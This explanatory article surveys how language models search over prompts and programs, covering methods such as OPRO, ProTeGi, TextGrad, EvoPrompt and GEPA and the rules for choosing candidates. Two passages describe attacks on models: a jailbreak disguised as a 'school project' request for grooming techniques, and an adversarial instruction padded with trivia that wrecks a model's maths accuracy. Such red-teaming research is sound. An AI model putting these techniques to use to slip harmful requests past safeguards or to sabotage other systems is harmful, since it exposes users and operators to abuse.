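# Language Models as Optimizers over Text: How the Search Works, and Where It Succeeds or Fails

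## What does it mean to search over text with a language model?

Optimization means looking for the best of many possible answers by some measure, such as the shortest delivery route, the fastest program or the chemical process with the highest yield. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. Since 2022 researchers have combined the two. The model writes possible answers, an automatic test scores them, and the scores go into the next prompt, where they can influence what the model writes next. The answer can be anything a person could write down, including a sentence, a route or a computer program.

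Language models are commonly used for prompt optimization, the search for the instruction that makes a fixed model perform best on a task. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer emails into folders for billing, delivery and everything else. The wording of the instruction affects how many emails the model sorts correctly, and nobody can tell beforehand which wording works best.

### The parts of a search

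Each possible instruction is a candidate, meaning one complete text that the search could return as its answer. Some papers call this a "solution", "artifact" or "state". The search space is the set of all candidates. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, here the share of emails that end up in the right folder. The evaluator scores each candidate. For the emails, it could be a short script that runs the sorting model on 100 messages that a clerk has already labeled with the correct folder, then counts the matches. In other tasks it might be a compiler, a simulator or a second language model. The proposer is the language model that writes new candidates. It may be the same model that sorts the emails or a different one.

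Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wrote the problem down for prompts as

$$\rho^\star = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\left[f(\rho, Q, A)\right]$$

Here ρ is an instruction, Q a question, A its right answer, and f the fixed model's score on that question when ρ comes before it. The 𝔼 is an average over every question the model could meet, which nobody can compute, so the evaluator estimates it by averaging over a sample. With 100 emails and a true accuracy of 75 percent, chance typically moves the score by about four points. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula for prompts, programs and machine-learning training scripts. They note that the average over questions drops out when the candidate solves a single fixed problem, such as packing circles as tightly as possible.

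Each evaluation uses resources, so a search has a budget, which is a limit on proposals, evaluations or dollars spent. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a prompt optimizer of the same name, measures the budget in rollouts. A rollout means running the system once and scoring the output. If each candidate is tested on 100 emails, 1,000 rollouts are enough to test ten candidates.

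In black-box optimization, the searcher receives only scores, never the formula or gradient of the objective. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box language model as one that gives the optimizer no gradients, no internal states and none of the numerical weightings behind its word choices. In practice, optimizers often receive more than these definitions allow. Zhou and colleagues also tried a score that requires access to the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and GEPA passes compiler errors and other written feedback to the proposer along with the scores.

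Some work called optimization with language models falls outside this definition. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes "tool-augmented" systems in which the model translates a problem from prose into equations and passes them to a conventional solver, which does the searching. The main risk in these systems is that the model writes the wrong equations.

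### The size of the space

Take instructions of exactly 50 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. Each of the 50 positions offers 20,000 choices, so the number of texts is

$$20{,}000^{50} = 2^{50} \times 10^{200} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{215}$$

Scoring every possible text is infeasible. A machine that had worked through a billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^27. Almost all possible texts are gibberish, but exhaustive search is still impractical after people narrow the space by hand. Acharya and colleagues divide a prompt into blocks (role, examples, output format and so on) and allow a finite list of variants for each. Ten blocks in a fixed order, with 20 variants each, make about ten trillion prompts.

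A very large space can still be searchable. Training a neural network is a search over billions of numbers, and it works because calculus supplies a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to all the numbers improves the objective fastest. Text can't be changed by such tiny amounts, and even close paraphrases can score very differently. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), using Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8 percent correct and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5 percent, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which merges the two, gave only 49.4 percent. Prompt edits can still have unexpected effects in more recent work. Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn that editing one section of a long prompt can alter behavior that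 another section governs, and they found that keeping the text of a safety clause unchanged did not preserve the behavior it was meant to secure.

### Propose, evaluate, select

The search runs in a loop. The proposer receives a description of the task and some earlier candidates with their scores, and writes several new candidates. The evaluator scores them. A selection rule then determines which candidates, old and new, go into the next prompt. The loop ends when the budget runs out or new candidates stop improving on the old ones, and the search returns the best candidate found.

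In an invented run for the emails, the proposer writes three candidates per round, and the selection rule keeps the two best so far.

| Round | Candidate | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sort this email. | 61 |
| 1 | Put this email in the right folder. | 58 |
| 1 | Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else. | 72 |
| 1 | You are a careful assistant. Sort this email. | 60 |
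| 2 | Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else. Answer in one word. | 79 |
| 2 | Is the customer asking about money or about a parcel? | 66 |
| 2 | Read the email twice, then choose billing, delivery or other. | 74 |
| 3 | Choose billing, delivery or other. Refund requests are billing. Answer in one word. | 83 |
| 3 | Answer in one word: billing, delivery or other. | 77 |
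| 3 | Name the customer's main problem in one word. | 52 |

After round 1 the rule keeps the candidates that scored 72 and 61, and after round 2 those that scored 79 and 74. The round 3 winner combines one parent's list of folders with the other's one-word answer and adds a remark about refunds. The scores contain nothing about refunds, so that idea must have come from example emails in the prompt or from the model's prior, meaning what its fixed weights make it likely to propose before it receives any scores. The run took ten evaluations and 1,000 calls to the sorting model. The final lead of 83 over 79 is no larger than the chance error worked out above, so a careful user would check the winner on fresh emails.

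Acharya and colleagues write the selection step compactly as

$$C_t = S_t(C_{t-1} \cup N_t)$$

where C is the set of candidates kept after each round, N the newly written ones and S the selection rule. In the email run S means "take the two highest". The formula is handy because it separates two things that published systems tend to mix up, how a method writes candidates and how it chooses among them.

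Real runs are longer than the invented one but look much like it. Yang and colleagues started PaLM 2-L on GSM8K with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5 on their training sample. The best instruction reached 63.2 at step 2, 71.3 at step 4 and 73.9 at step 5. At step 6 the proposer, a version of the same model with extra training in following instructions, wrote "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2. A hundred steps later the best score was 80.2. Their default of 200 steps with eight proposals each produces 1,600 candidates, a tiny fraction of the possible instructions. In 2026 there was less to gain on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run the search and raised the small model Llama 3.1-8B from 81.2 to 83.4 percent on the test questions.

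### What the model replaces

Loops of this kind are much older than language models. Evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates, changes some of them at random, and keeps the better ones. When the candidates are programs, this is called genetic programming. Random changes work well on lists of numbers, where a small change usually has a small effect, but they work badly on code. *Satori-SWE* (2025) points out that a random edit often introduces an undefined variable or another error that breaks the program before it can be scored.

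In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and had learned from records of edits that human programmers had made to their code. They tested it on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, in which they planted up to five bugs: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. A single change had to fix all the bugs. Random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts at the five-bug version, while the language model could fix all five. The test favors the language model, since programmers often correct misnamed variables and the model had trained on many corrections. Still, it shows clearly that the language model makes several changes that fit together, while random mutation has to find each one by chance.

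A call to a language model takes far more computation than a random edit, so a search of this kind usually tries far fewer candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, put the difference at thousands or even millions of times fewer than in ordinary local search. Each proposal therefore has to be much better than a random one, and that depends on the prior. Zhou and colleagues describe the proposer as sampling from the instructions that are probable *given* the examples and a high score. As a rough calculation, if the prior cut the sensible choices at each of 50 positions from 20,000 to ten, the space would shrink from 10^215 texts to 10^50, which is still far too many to search without using the scores as a guide.

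### Searching with the model's own gradients

Another family of methods also alters prompts automatically but gets its proposals from inside the model. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, add a few "trigger" tokens (words or pieces of words) to an input and replace them one at a time. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculus can say how the probability of the right answer would respond to a small change in those numbers. For each position the method computes

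$$\boldsymbol{w}^{T}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

for every token in the vocabulary, where **w** is that token's embedding and y the right label. The result estimates what swapping the token in would do. It is only an estimate, because a swap is a jump and the gradient describes tiny steps, so the method takes the most promising tokens, runs the model on each and keeps the best.

AutoPrompt thus also has an evaluator and a selection rule, but its proposer is different. Its best prompt for judging film reviews with the 2020-era model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which reached 91.4 percent accuracy, against 85.2 percent for a prompt written by hand. No person would write that prompt, and a language model acting as proposer would be very unlikely to. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access over the internet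 may not provide, as Zhou and colleagues observed in 2022. Papers on prompt optimization often use the term "textual gradients" too, but they mean critiques in ordinary language, which involve no calculus.

### Fixed weights and a growing context

Swapping random mutation for a language model changes how the search learns from its scores. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, set the two cases side by side. Let x be a candidate, y the signal that comes back for it, and k the number of the step. A classical black-box optimizer has parameters θ, and a rule U revises them after every signal:

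$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, x_k, y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = q(\theta_k)$$

In Bayesian optimization, for instance, θ describes a statistical model of the objective that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every point. The next candidate is a point where the two together look most promising. In CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method, θ is the center, width and shape of the distribution from which the method samples the next candidates. θ starts with no information about the task and gains it only from the scores.

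For a language model, θ stands for the weights, and they do not change during the run. Each signal goes into the context c, the text in the prompt, which a surrounding program π keeps up to date:

$$c_k = \pi(c_{k-1}, x_k, y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = q(\theta, c_k)$$

A language model can make a good first guess, whereas a classical optimizer starts with no knowledge of the problem. But training has already fixed how the model turns its input into a proposal, and new scores change only the input. Redko and colleagues infer that the method should do well where the weights already hold relevant knowledge and badly elsewhere. Their experiments, on models up to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly support this.

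The contrast is a little less clean than the equations make it look. A simple Bayesian optimizer with fixed settings can recompute its whole statistical model from the past scores at every step, so it can also be described as a fixed rule applied to a growing record. But its rule is a known formula for turning evidence into predictions, whereas the way a language model uses past scores is a by-product of its training, and only experiments can show whether it does anything similar.

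The model's weights can also change during the search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training the open model gpt-oss-120b on its own scored attempts at a single problem. A run had 50 training steps, with 512 attempts per step, and cost about $500. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a cheaper method that leaves the weights fixed and repeatedly rewrites an external memory of what the search has tried.

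### From mutation operator to agent

Lehman and colleagues' work appeared in June 2022, and by November Zhou and colleagues had applied the idea to prompts with Automatic Prompt Engineer. Its instructions for the model InstructGPT matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one test set. In September 2023, Yang and colleagues followed with Optimization by Prompting (OPRO), which places a scored list of past candidates in the prompt. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from the same period, searched over programs, evolving single functions of 10 to 20 lines with millions of samples from small models. Its successor, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), evolves whole files of code with thousands of samples from stronger models. AlphaEvolve opened to selected Google Cloud customers that December (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and has been generally available since July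 2026. In all of these systems, a fixed outer program decides which candidates to build on and how to spend the budget. In August 2026, Li and colleagues removed most of that program and let a single agent, a language model that can run tools, choose what to test, when to go back and when to stop. By November, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) described teams of agents that share results through wikis and hold conferences while they write programs for quantum computers. Ordinary computers can test such programs only on small cases, so the proof checker Lean verifies their correctness and resource use. The agents' quantum arithmetic improved on earlier baselines by up to 290 times.

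## How is the model prompted to propose candidates?

In most of these searches the proposer's weights stay fixed, so past results can affect the next candidate only through the prompt. Since 2022, researchers have put five main kinds of information in that prompt: solved examples, old candidates and their scores, descriptions of errors, candidates to combine, and full records of the steps the system took to reach its answer.

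### Examples only

The simplest design gives the proposer neither earlier candidates nor scores. For Automatic Prompt Engineer, Zhou and colleagues gave the model five input-output pairs from a task's training data and asked for the instruction that would turn those inputs into those outputs. For the email task of the previous section, the prompt would contain five emails, each with its correct folder, and a request for the instruction the clerk was following. Each call returns one candidate. Because the model picks its words partly at random, repeated calls with the same prompt produce a varied pool, which the evaluator scores. Drawing N independent candidates from one prompt and keeping the best is called best-of-N sampling.

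Most language models write from left to right, so a prompt that asks them for a missing instruction has to put it at the end. Because people usually put instructions at the start, Zhou and colleagues also used models that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, and left the gap where an instruction would normally go.

"Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" (2022) tested OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The best candidate improved with diminishing gains as the pool grew from 4 to 128 instructions, and it matched human-written instructions at 64. The quality of the proposals varied by task. Every instruction the largest model proposed for turning nouns into plurals worked reasonably well, but about half of its proposals for a harder task were off-topic.

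They also tried a second stage, in which the model paraphrased each of the best candidates. The average quality of the pool rose for about three rounds, but the top candidate usually stayed the same, probably because a paraphrase of a good instruction adds no information about the task. They therefore left this stage out by default.

The method also found a phrase for starting a mathematical answer, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ends with a few words about getting the right answer. With InstructGPT, it scored 43.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 40.7 percent for the well-known "Let's think step by step." A year later, Yang and colleagues tried both phrases on PaLM 2-L, and the newer one scored 58.8 percent, 13 points below the older one. Short phrases like these seem to suit some models and not others.

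### Scored history

In Optimization by Prompting (OPRO), a 2023 method from Yang and colleagues, the prompt begins with a list of earlier instructions and their scores in ascending order, so the best comes last. A few solved examples follow, each with a placeholder where the new instruction will go. The prompt ends by asking the model for a new instruction that differs from the earlier ones and scores as high as possible, written in square brackets so that a program can extract it.

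For the invented email run, after two rounds, such a prompt would look roughly like this:

> Here are some instructions and their scores, from worst to best.
>
> Sort this email. Score: 61
>
> Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else. Score: 72
>
> Read the email twice, then choose billing, delivery or other. Score: 74
>
> Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else. Answer in one word. Score: 79
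>
> Your instruction will replace the word INS in this example. Email: "I sent the shoes back two weeks ago and still have no money." INS. Right answer: billing.
>
> Write a new instruction, unlike the ones above, with the highest score you can reach. Put it in square brackets.

The model might return "[Choose billing, delivery or other. Answer in one word.]" The prompt contains four scores and one example but no information about why any instruction failed, so the model has to guess which feature raised the scores. Asking for one word is a reasonable guess, because adding that request to the instruction that scored 72 produced the one that scored 79.

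The real prompts contained the 20 best instructions so far and three randomly chosen examples. At each step, the researchers sent the same prompt to the model eight times. With PaLM 2-L answering the questions, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2 percent on the GSM8K test questions, against 71.8 percent for "Let's think step by step." The gain was smaller with text-bison, a relative of PaLM 2-L that Google had trained to follow instructions. Its best instruction scored 68.5 percent, against 64.4 percent.

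On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the instructions from the search beat "Let's think step by step." by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The largest gains were around 50 points. These results date from 2023 and come from models that are now outdated. In 2026, Li and colleagues gained only about two points on GSM8K.

Some of the improvement came from writing task knowledge into the instruction. One BIG-Bench task asks for the funniest alteration of a film or artist's name. The search started from an empty instruction, which scored 64 percent on the training sample, and after 38 steps found one that scored 82 percent. That instruction explained that a few letters should be changed so that the new word sounds similar, and it gave examples such as "Schindler's Lost".

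To test whether the history mattered, Yang and colleagues drew 50 instructions from a single prompt that contained the task examples and only the starting instruction with its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 percent on the test set. The ordinary search had found an instruction that scored 76.3 percent within six steps of eight proposals each, or at most 48 candidates. Zhou and colleagues had found that repeated rounds hardly helped Automatic Prompt Engineer. The two results are compatible because in that method's later rounds the model had to keep the meaning of an old instruction, while in OPRO it could compare 20 old instructions and write something different.

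### Critique, then edit

Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the random examples in the prompt with ones the earlier instructions had got wrong. The results barely changed, and they concluded that the errors alone do not tell the model enough about their cause. ProTeGi, an earlier method from Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, first asks the model to name the cause of the errors and then asks for a new instruction.

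It takes two prompts. For the emails, the first would be:

> My instruction for sorting emails is "Say whether this email is about billing, delivery or something else. Answer in one word." The model chose delivery for these two emails, but both belong in billing: "I sent the shoes back two weeks ago and still have no money." "The courier made me pay 12 euros at the door." Give two reasons why the instruction may have failed here.

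One of the two answers might be "The instruction does not cover emails that mention both a parcel and money." The second prompt contains the same instruction and failed emails, this reason, and a request for an improved instruction. The model could then return "Choose billing, delivery or other. If the customer wants money back or disputes a charge, choose billing, even if the email mentions a parcel. Answer in one word."

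Neither prompt contains a score. The prompts include information about what went wrong on particular emails but not about how the instruction compares with others, which is nearly the reverse of OPRO. In the original experiments, the researchers ran each instruction on 64 examples, sorted the errors into groups of four, and asked for four reasons per group and one rewrite per reason. They then had the model paraphrase each rewrite twice, a step borrowed from Automatic Prompt Engineer, so each group of errors yielded twelve candidates.

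Pryzant and colleagues call the critique a "gradient" because it points to what is making the prompt worse, and the edit moves the prompt the other way. The analogy is loose, because following a written critique is not guaranteed to raise the score. Some of their own examples went wrong. In one, the starting prompt asked whether a message was a "jailbreak" attack, an attempt to get around an AI system's protections. It missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The rewritten prompt then asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task.

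On four classification tasks, with a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by about 15 percent on average and paraphrasing alone by about 4 percent. In a larger test that repeated each search twelve times on a small budget, its lead over paraphrasing was five points on jailbreak detection and one or two points on the other three tasks. Performance peaked after about three steps. Model quality mattered much more. On the jailbreak task, the method scored 0.55 out of 1 with the original GPT-3 and 0.88 with GPT-4.

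*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems that chain several model calls. Suppose the company's software condenses each email to one line, then chooses a folder from that line. When the folder is wrong, either step may be at fault. TextGrad works backwards. A model first criticizes the final choice. In another call, it receives the summary and that criticism, and explains how the summary should change. A further call turns this explanation into advice on the instruction that produced the summary. Finally, an update prompt lists all the advice on that instruction and asks for a new version. The paper's simplified template for this prompt ends "Incorporate the criticisms, and produce a new variable." A chain with n links needs at most n extra model calls per round to collect the advice.

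The same prompts work on any text in the chain, so the user can also improve a single answer or piece of code instead of an instruction. In one prompt search, an instruction for a counting task began as little more than a request to reason step by step. The optimized version had the model list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total, and accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 percent. The model was GPT-3.5, so this result is also dated.

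### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods mutate single candidates and also combine pairs of them, which is called crossover. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to perform both operations on instructions. In the simpler version, the prompt contains two parent instructions, a demonstration of the procedure, and a request to combine the parents and then alter the result. It includes no scores or examples of the task. A separate program chooses the parents and is more likely to pick higher-scoring instructions. After each round, it keeps the ten best.

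The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. It creates a new list y from three old ones with the rule

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a} + F(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{c})$$

Here **b** − **c** is the difference between two candidates, F is a number that scales it, and **a** is the candidate that receives the change. Guo and colleagues translated each part into a request in words. The model finds where two instructions differ, rewrites only those parts, works them into the best instruction so far, and crosses the result with another member of the population. The shared parts are left alone on the reasoning that they have probably helped the candidates survive. For example, given "Read the email twice, then choose billing, delivery or other" and "Quickly choose billing, delivery or other", the model would keep the list of folders and rewrite only "Read the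 email twice" and "Quickly".

There is some evidence that rewriting only the parts that differ between prompts works better than rewriting everything. When the small open model Alpaca-7b classified sentences as subjective or objective, its accuracy was 75.6 percent with the first method and 69.9 percent with the second. On a text simplification task, the gap was half a point. Across BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5 averaged 71.5 percent with "Let's think step by step.", 74.2 percent with the plainer version of the search, and 75.0 percent with the differential version.

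A proposer that never sees the task depends on its starting population. Guo and colleagues started EvoPrompt from instructions that people had written. Yang and colleagues started it from two generic sentences, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", and its results on GSM8K got worse during the search, while their own method improved. On a BIG-Bench test about sports, they gave it starting instructions that named the task, and its differential evolution version found better ones. They were comparing a rival with their own method, but their explanation that EvoPrompt depends on its starting instructions is convincing, because nothing in its prompt tells the model that the GSM8K problems are about arithmetic. The best instruction could also be odd. For grading film reviews on a five-point scale, it began "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen", and it scored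 52.3 percent against 42.9 for the standard instruction.

### Reflection on a full record

GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) gives the proposer the most information per example. It runs the current system on three training examples and records each model call's input, reasoning and output. The evaluator adds a score and written feedback explaining it. A language model then receives all this material, along with the current instruction for one step of the system, and writes a replacement instruction. GEPA revises the steps in turn.

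Go back to the email software with two steps. When the turn of the summarizing step comes, the prompt would look like this, in simplified form:

> The instruction for this step is: "Summarize the email in one line." Example 1. Input: "I sent the shoes back two weeks ago and still have no money." Output: "Customer returned a pair of shoes." Feedback: The software put this email under delivery, but it belongs under billing because the customer is waiting for a refund. Score: 0. [Examples 2 and 3 follow in the same form.] Work out in detail what this task requires. Then write a new instruction that includes any special facts about the task that a newcomer would lack and any general strategy that worked.

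The new instruction might be "Summarize the email in one line for a colleague who will choose between billing, delivery and other. Always keep any refund, charge or payment, even if the email is mostly about a parcel." A critic given only the email and the wrong folder would probably have blamed the folder-choosing instruction, even though that step never received the word "money".

GEPA's real prompt tells the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the assistant may not have this information later. As a result, GEPA's instructions read like short manuals. For a system that answers questions from several Wikipedia articles, one instruction started as a single line that named the input and output fields. The evolved version explains that the first search usually covers one entity and that the missing article often concerns something broader.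 For example, if a question is about a region's population and the first result describes only one parish in it, the system needs to search for the region.

GEPA tests the new instruction on the same three examples. If the score improves, it runs the candidate on a validation set, which it uses to choose among candidates and keeps separate from the test set that gives the final score. It then adds the candidate to the pool of possible parents.

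#### Choosing parents by their strengths

GEPA chooses which candidate to improve next by looking at which does best on each validation example, whereas most methods would choose the one with the highest average. Suppose there are four validation emails. Candidate A gets the first three right, B gets the first two, and C gets only the fourth. GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every email and better on one. A leads on three emails and C on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. C has a poor average, but it contains something that solves the fourth email, and a candidate derived from C may keep that and solve the others too.

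Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. Over four tasks, the per-example rule improved on the untuned system by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the candidate with the best average and 5.1 for keeping the top four candidates. The search with the best-average rule tended to find one improvement early and then use up its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

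GEPA can also combine two candidates that share an ancestor, without using a language model. If one descendant has improved the summarizing instruction and the other the folder instruction, a program takes the improved instruction from each. Across six tasks, this merging raised the average score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.9 to 52.4.

#### Against reinforcement learning

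The usual alternative to searching for a better prompt is to train the model's weights on the same scores. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that tries several answers to each question and adjusts the weights toward those that score above the group's average. It always received 24,000 rollouts. The test scores are percentages.

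| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the articles that bear on a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: keeping private details from an outside model | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: obeying exact rules about the answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
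| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35 times fewer", comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO was a weak baseline on that task, scoring slightly below the untuned model. GEPA's lead on LiveBench was less than one question on a test of about 120, and GRPO clearly beat it on AIME.

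In GEPA's two large wins, on HotpotQA and HoVer, the feedback lists the articles that the system failed to retrieve, while GRPO learns from the score alone. The comparison therefore varies both what is optimized (prompts or weights) and how detailed the feedback is, and the table can't separate the two effects. GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the validation set. Only 79 to 737 rollouts per task, counted until it found the best prompt, supplied examples for the model to reflect on.

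The comparison with other prompt optimizers is fairer, because all of them had about the same rollout budget on GPT-4.1 Mini, a 2025 model. Averaged over the six tasks, the untuned system scored 53.0, TextGrad 59.1 and GEPA 65.2. TextGrad received the same scores and written feedback as GEPA, except for comments on individual steps, so much of GEPA's lead probably comes from how it chooses parents, as in the Qwen3 test. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points when used unchanged, more than TextGrad gained by optimizing for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. An explanation of the task is useful to any model that can read it, which may be why these prompts transfer better than a phrase like "Let's work this out".

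Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective, so that it searched for an instruction that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The instruction it found had trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the ordinary sentences. It reduced accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal answer placeholder instead of a number.

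The method is now in ordinary use, for example in the open-source toolkit DSPy. In its tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a smaller model with an optimized prompt wrote haiku that scored higher than those of GPT-5.4 (82.4 percent) with an unoptimized prompt. Part of the difference is due to the one-line starting instruction, which told the larger model little about the scoring. GEPA can also optimize text other than prompts. According to the documentation page *reflective evolution*, its default template for optimizing any text contains the current text, data on how it performed and a request for a better version.

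### What to show, and how much to change

Anyone who builds such a prompt has to decide how much of the search to put into it. The methods differ widely.

| Method | Earlier candidates in the prompt | Task examples | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Prompt Engineer (2022) | none | 5, solved | no |
| OPRO (2023) | the 20 best | 3, solved | one per candidate |
| ProTeGi (2023) | 1 | 4, all errors | no |
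| EvoPrompt, differential version (2023) | 4 | none | no |
| GEPA (2025) | 1 | 3, with the full record | one per example |

Yang and colleagues tested several of these choices in 2023, using PaLM 2-L to propose instructions and text-bison to answer the questions. They used GSM8K and one BIG-Bench task and averaged three runs. Listing old instructions from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order. They suspect this is because text near the end of the prompt influences the model more. Removing the scores while keeping the order made the search worse. Three task examples were much better than none, but ten were not reliably better than three, perhaps because a long block of examples makes the model give less weight to the history. Today's models handle far longer prompts, so these limits may have changed.

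GEPA needs only one earlier candidate in the prompt because that candidate already contains the lessons of its ancestors. But the prompt has no record of failed attempts, so the model can propose the same bad idea again. TextGrad can optionally add earlier versions of the text to the update prompt.

Temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is. At 0 the model always takes the likeliest word. Yang and colleagues tried five values from 0 to 2 and got the best results at 1.0. At 0 and 0.5 the proposer often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it tended to ignore the history. Pryzant and colleagues also used 1.0 for writing critiques and candidates, but they used 0 for the model that did the task so that randomness in its answers would not add noise to the scores. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5. Their prompts contain different parents each time, which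 also adds variety.

When the total number of proposals is fixed, generating more per prompt also means running fewer rounds. A round with more proposals is less likely to yield nothing useful, but the model generates them all without seeing each other's scores. Yang and colleagues compared 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 proposals per round, holding the total constant, and found that 8 worked best overall.

The last choice is how much of the text to change. In OPRO the model writes a new instruction from scratch each time, which takes little compute when an instruction is one sentence long. Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how much to edit, and suggested that future versions could request large or small changes, much like setting the step size in gradient descent. EvoPrompt's differential version keeps the parts that two good instructions share. GEPA rewrites the whole instruction for one step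 and leaves the instructions for other steps unchanged. When an instruction is a page long, a complete rewrite can drop a useful rule added in an earlier round. In GEPA, only the scores can reveal this. If none of the three examples in the first test needs the rule, the rewrite can still pass, and the loss then shows up only on the validation set.

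## How are candidates selected?

In the invented email run, every choice followed a single rule ("keep the two highest"). A larger search also needs a way to pick the parent, the old candidate that goes into the next prompt for the model to change, and a way to divide its evaluations among the new candidates. Most of the rules for this are older than language models. They differ mainly in how they balance exploitation (improving candidates that already score well) against exploration (trying less familiar ones).

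In the formulas below, s(x) is the score of candidate x, and H is the set of all candidates scored so far.

### Independent draws, greedy search and annealing

Best-of-N sampling uses the scores only once, at the end, to pick one of its N draws:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}} s(x)$$

If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1/100, at least one of 100 draws succeeds 63 percent of the time, and it takes 299 draws to reach 95 percent. The draws can run in parallel, and a misleading early score doesn't affect later draws, but later draws are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

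Greedy search always builds on the best candidate so far:

$$\text{parent} = \arg\max_{x \in H} s(x)$$

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its baseline. The proposer writes several changed versions of the parent, the evaluator scores them, and the step repeats. The runs with small Qwen models had 100 steps of 16 proposals, or 1,600 in total. The same budget would also allow 1,600 steps of one proposal each. Every improvement would then help the next proposal, but the proposals could not run in parallel.

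Some versions of greedy search accept a new candidate only if it scores strictly higher, while others also accept an equal score. Accepting ties lets the search move between candidates with the same score, which sometimes leads to a better one. Both versions get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that none of the proposer's likely changes can improve.

Simulated annealing is a way out. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate x′ in place of x with probability

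$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\left(\frac{s(x') - s(x)}{T}\right)$$

T is the temperature, which the user sets. It is separate from the temperature that controls the language model's word choice. At T = 0.02, the search accepts a drop of 0.02 in the score 37 percent of the time and a drop of 0.06 only 5 percent of the time. The temperature usually falls by a fixed factor each round, so the search often accepts worse candidates at first and is nearly greedy by the end.

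*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) applied annealing to a set of rules for diagnosing breast cancer, validated on 114 patients. The temperature started at 0.054 and fell by 30 percent each round. A new rule set that misdiagnosed one more patient than the current one had an 85 percent chance of being accepted in the first round and about a 25 percent chance in the seventh. *A2DEPT* (2026), a system that evolves whole algorithms, raises the temperature again when the best score stops improving.

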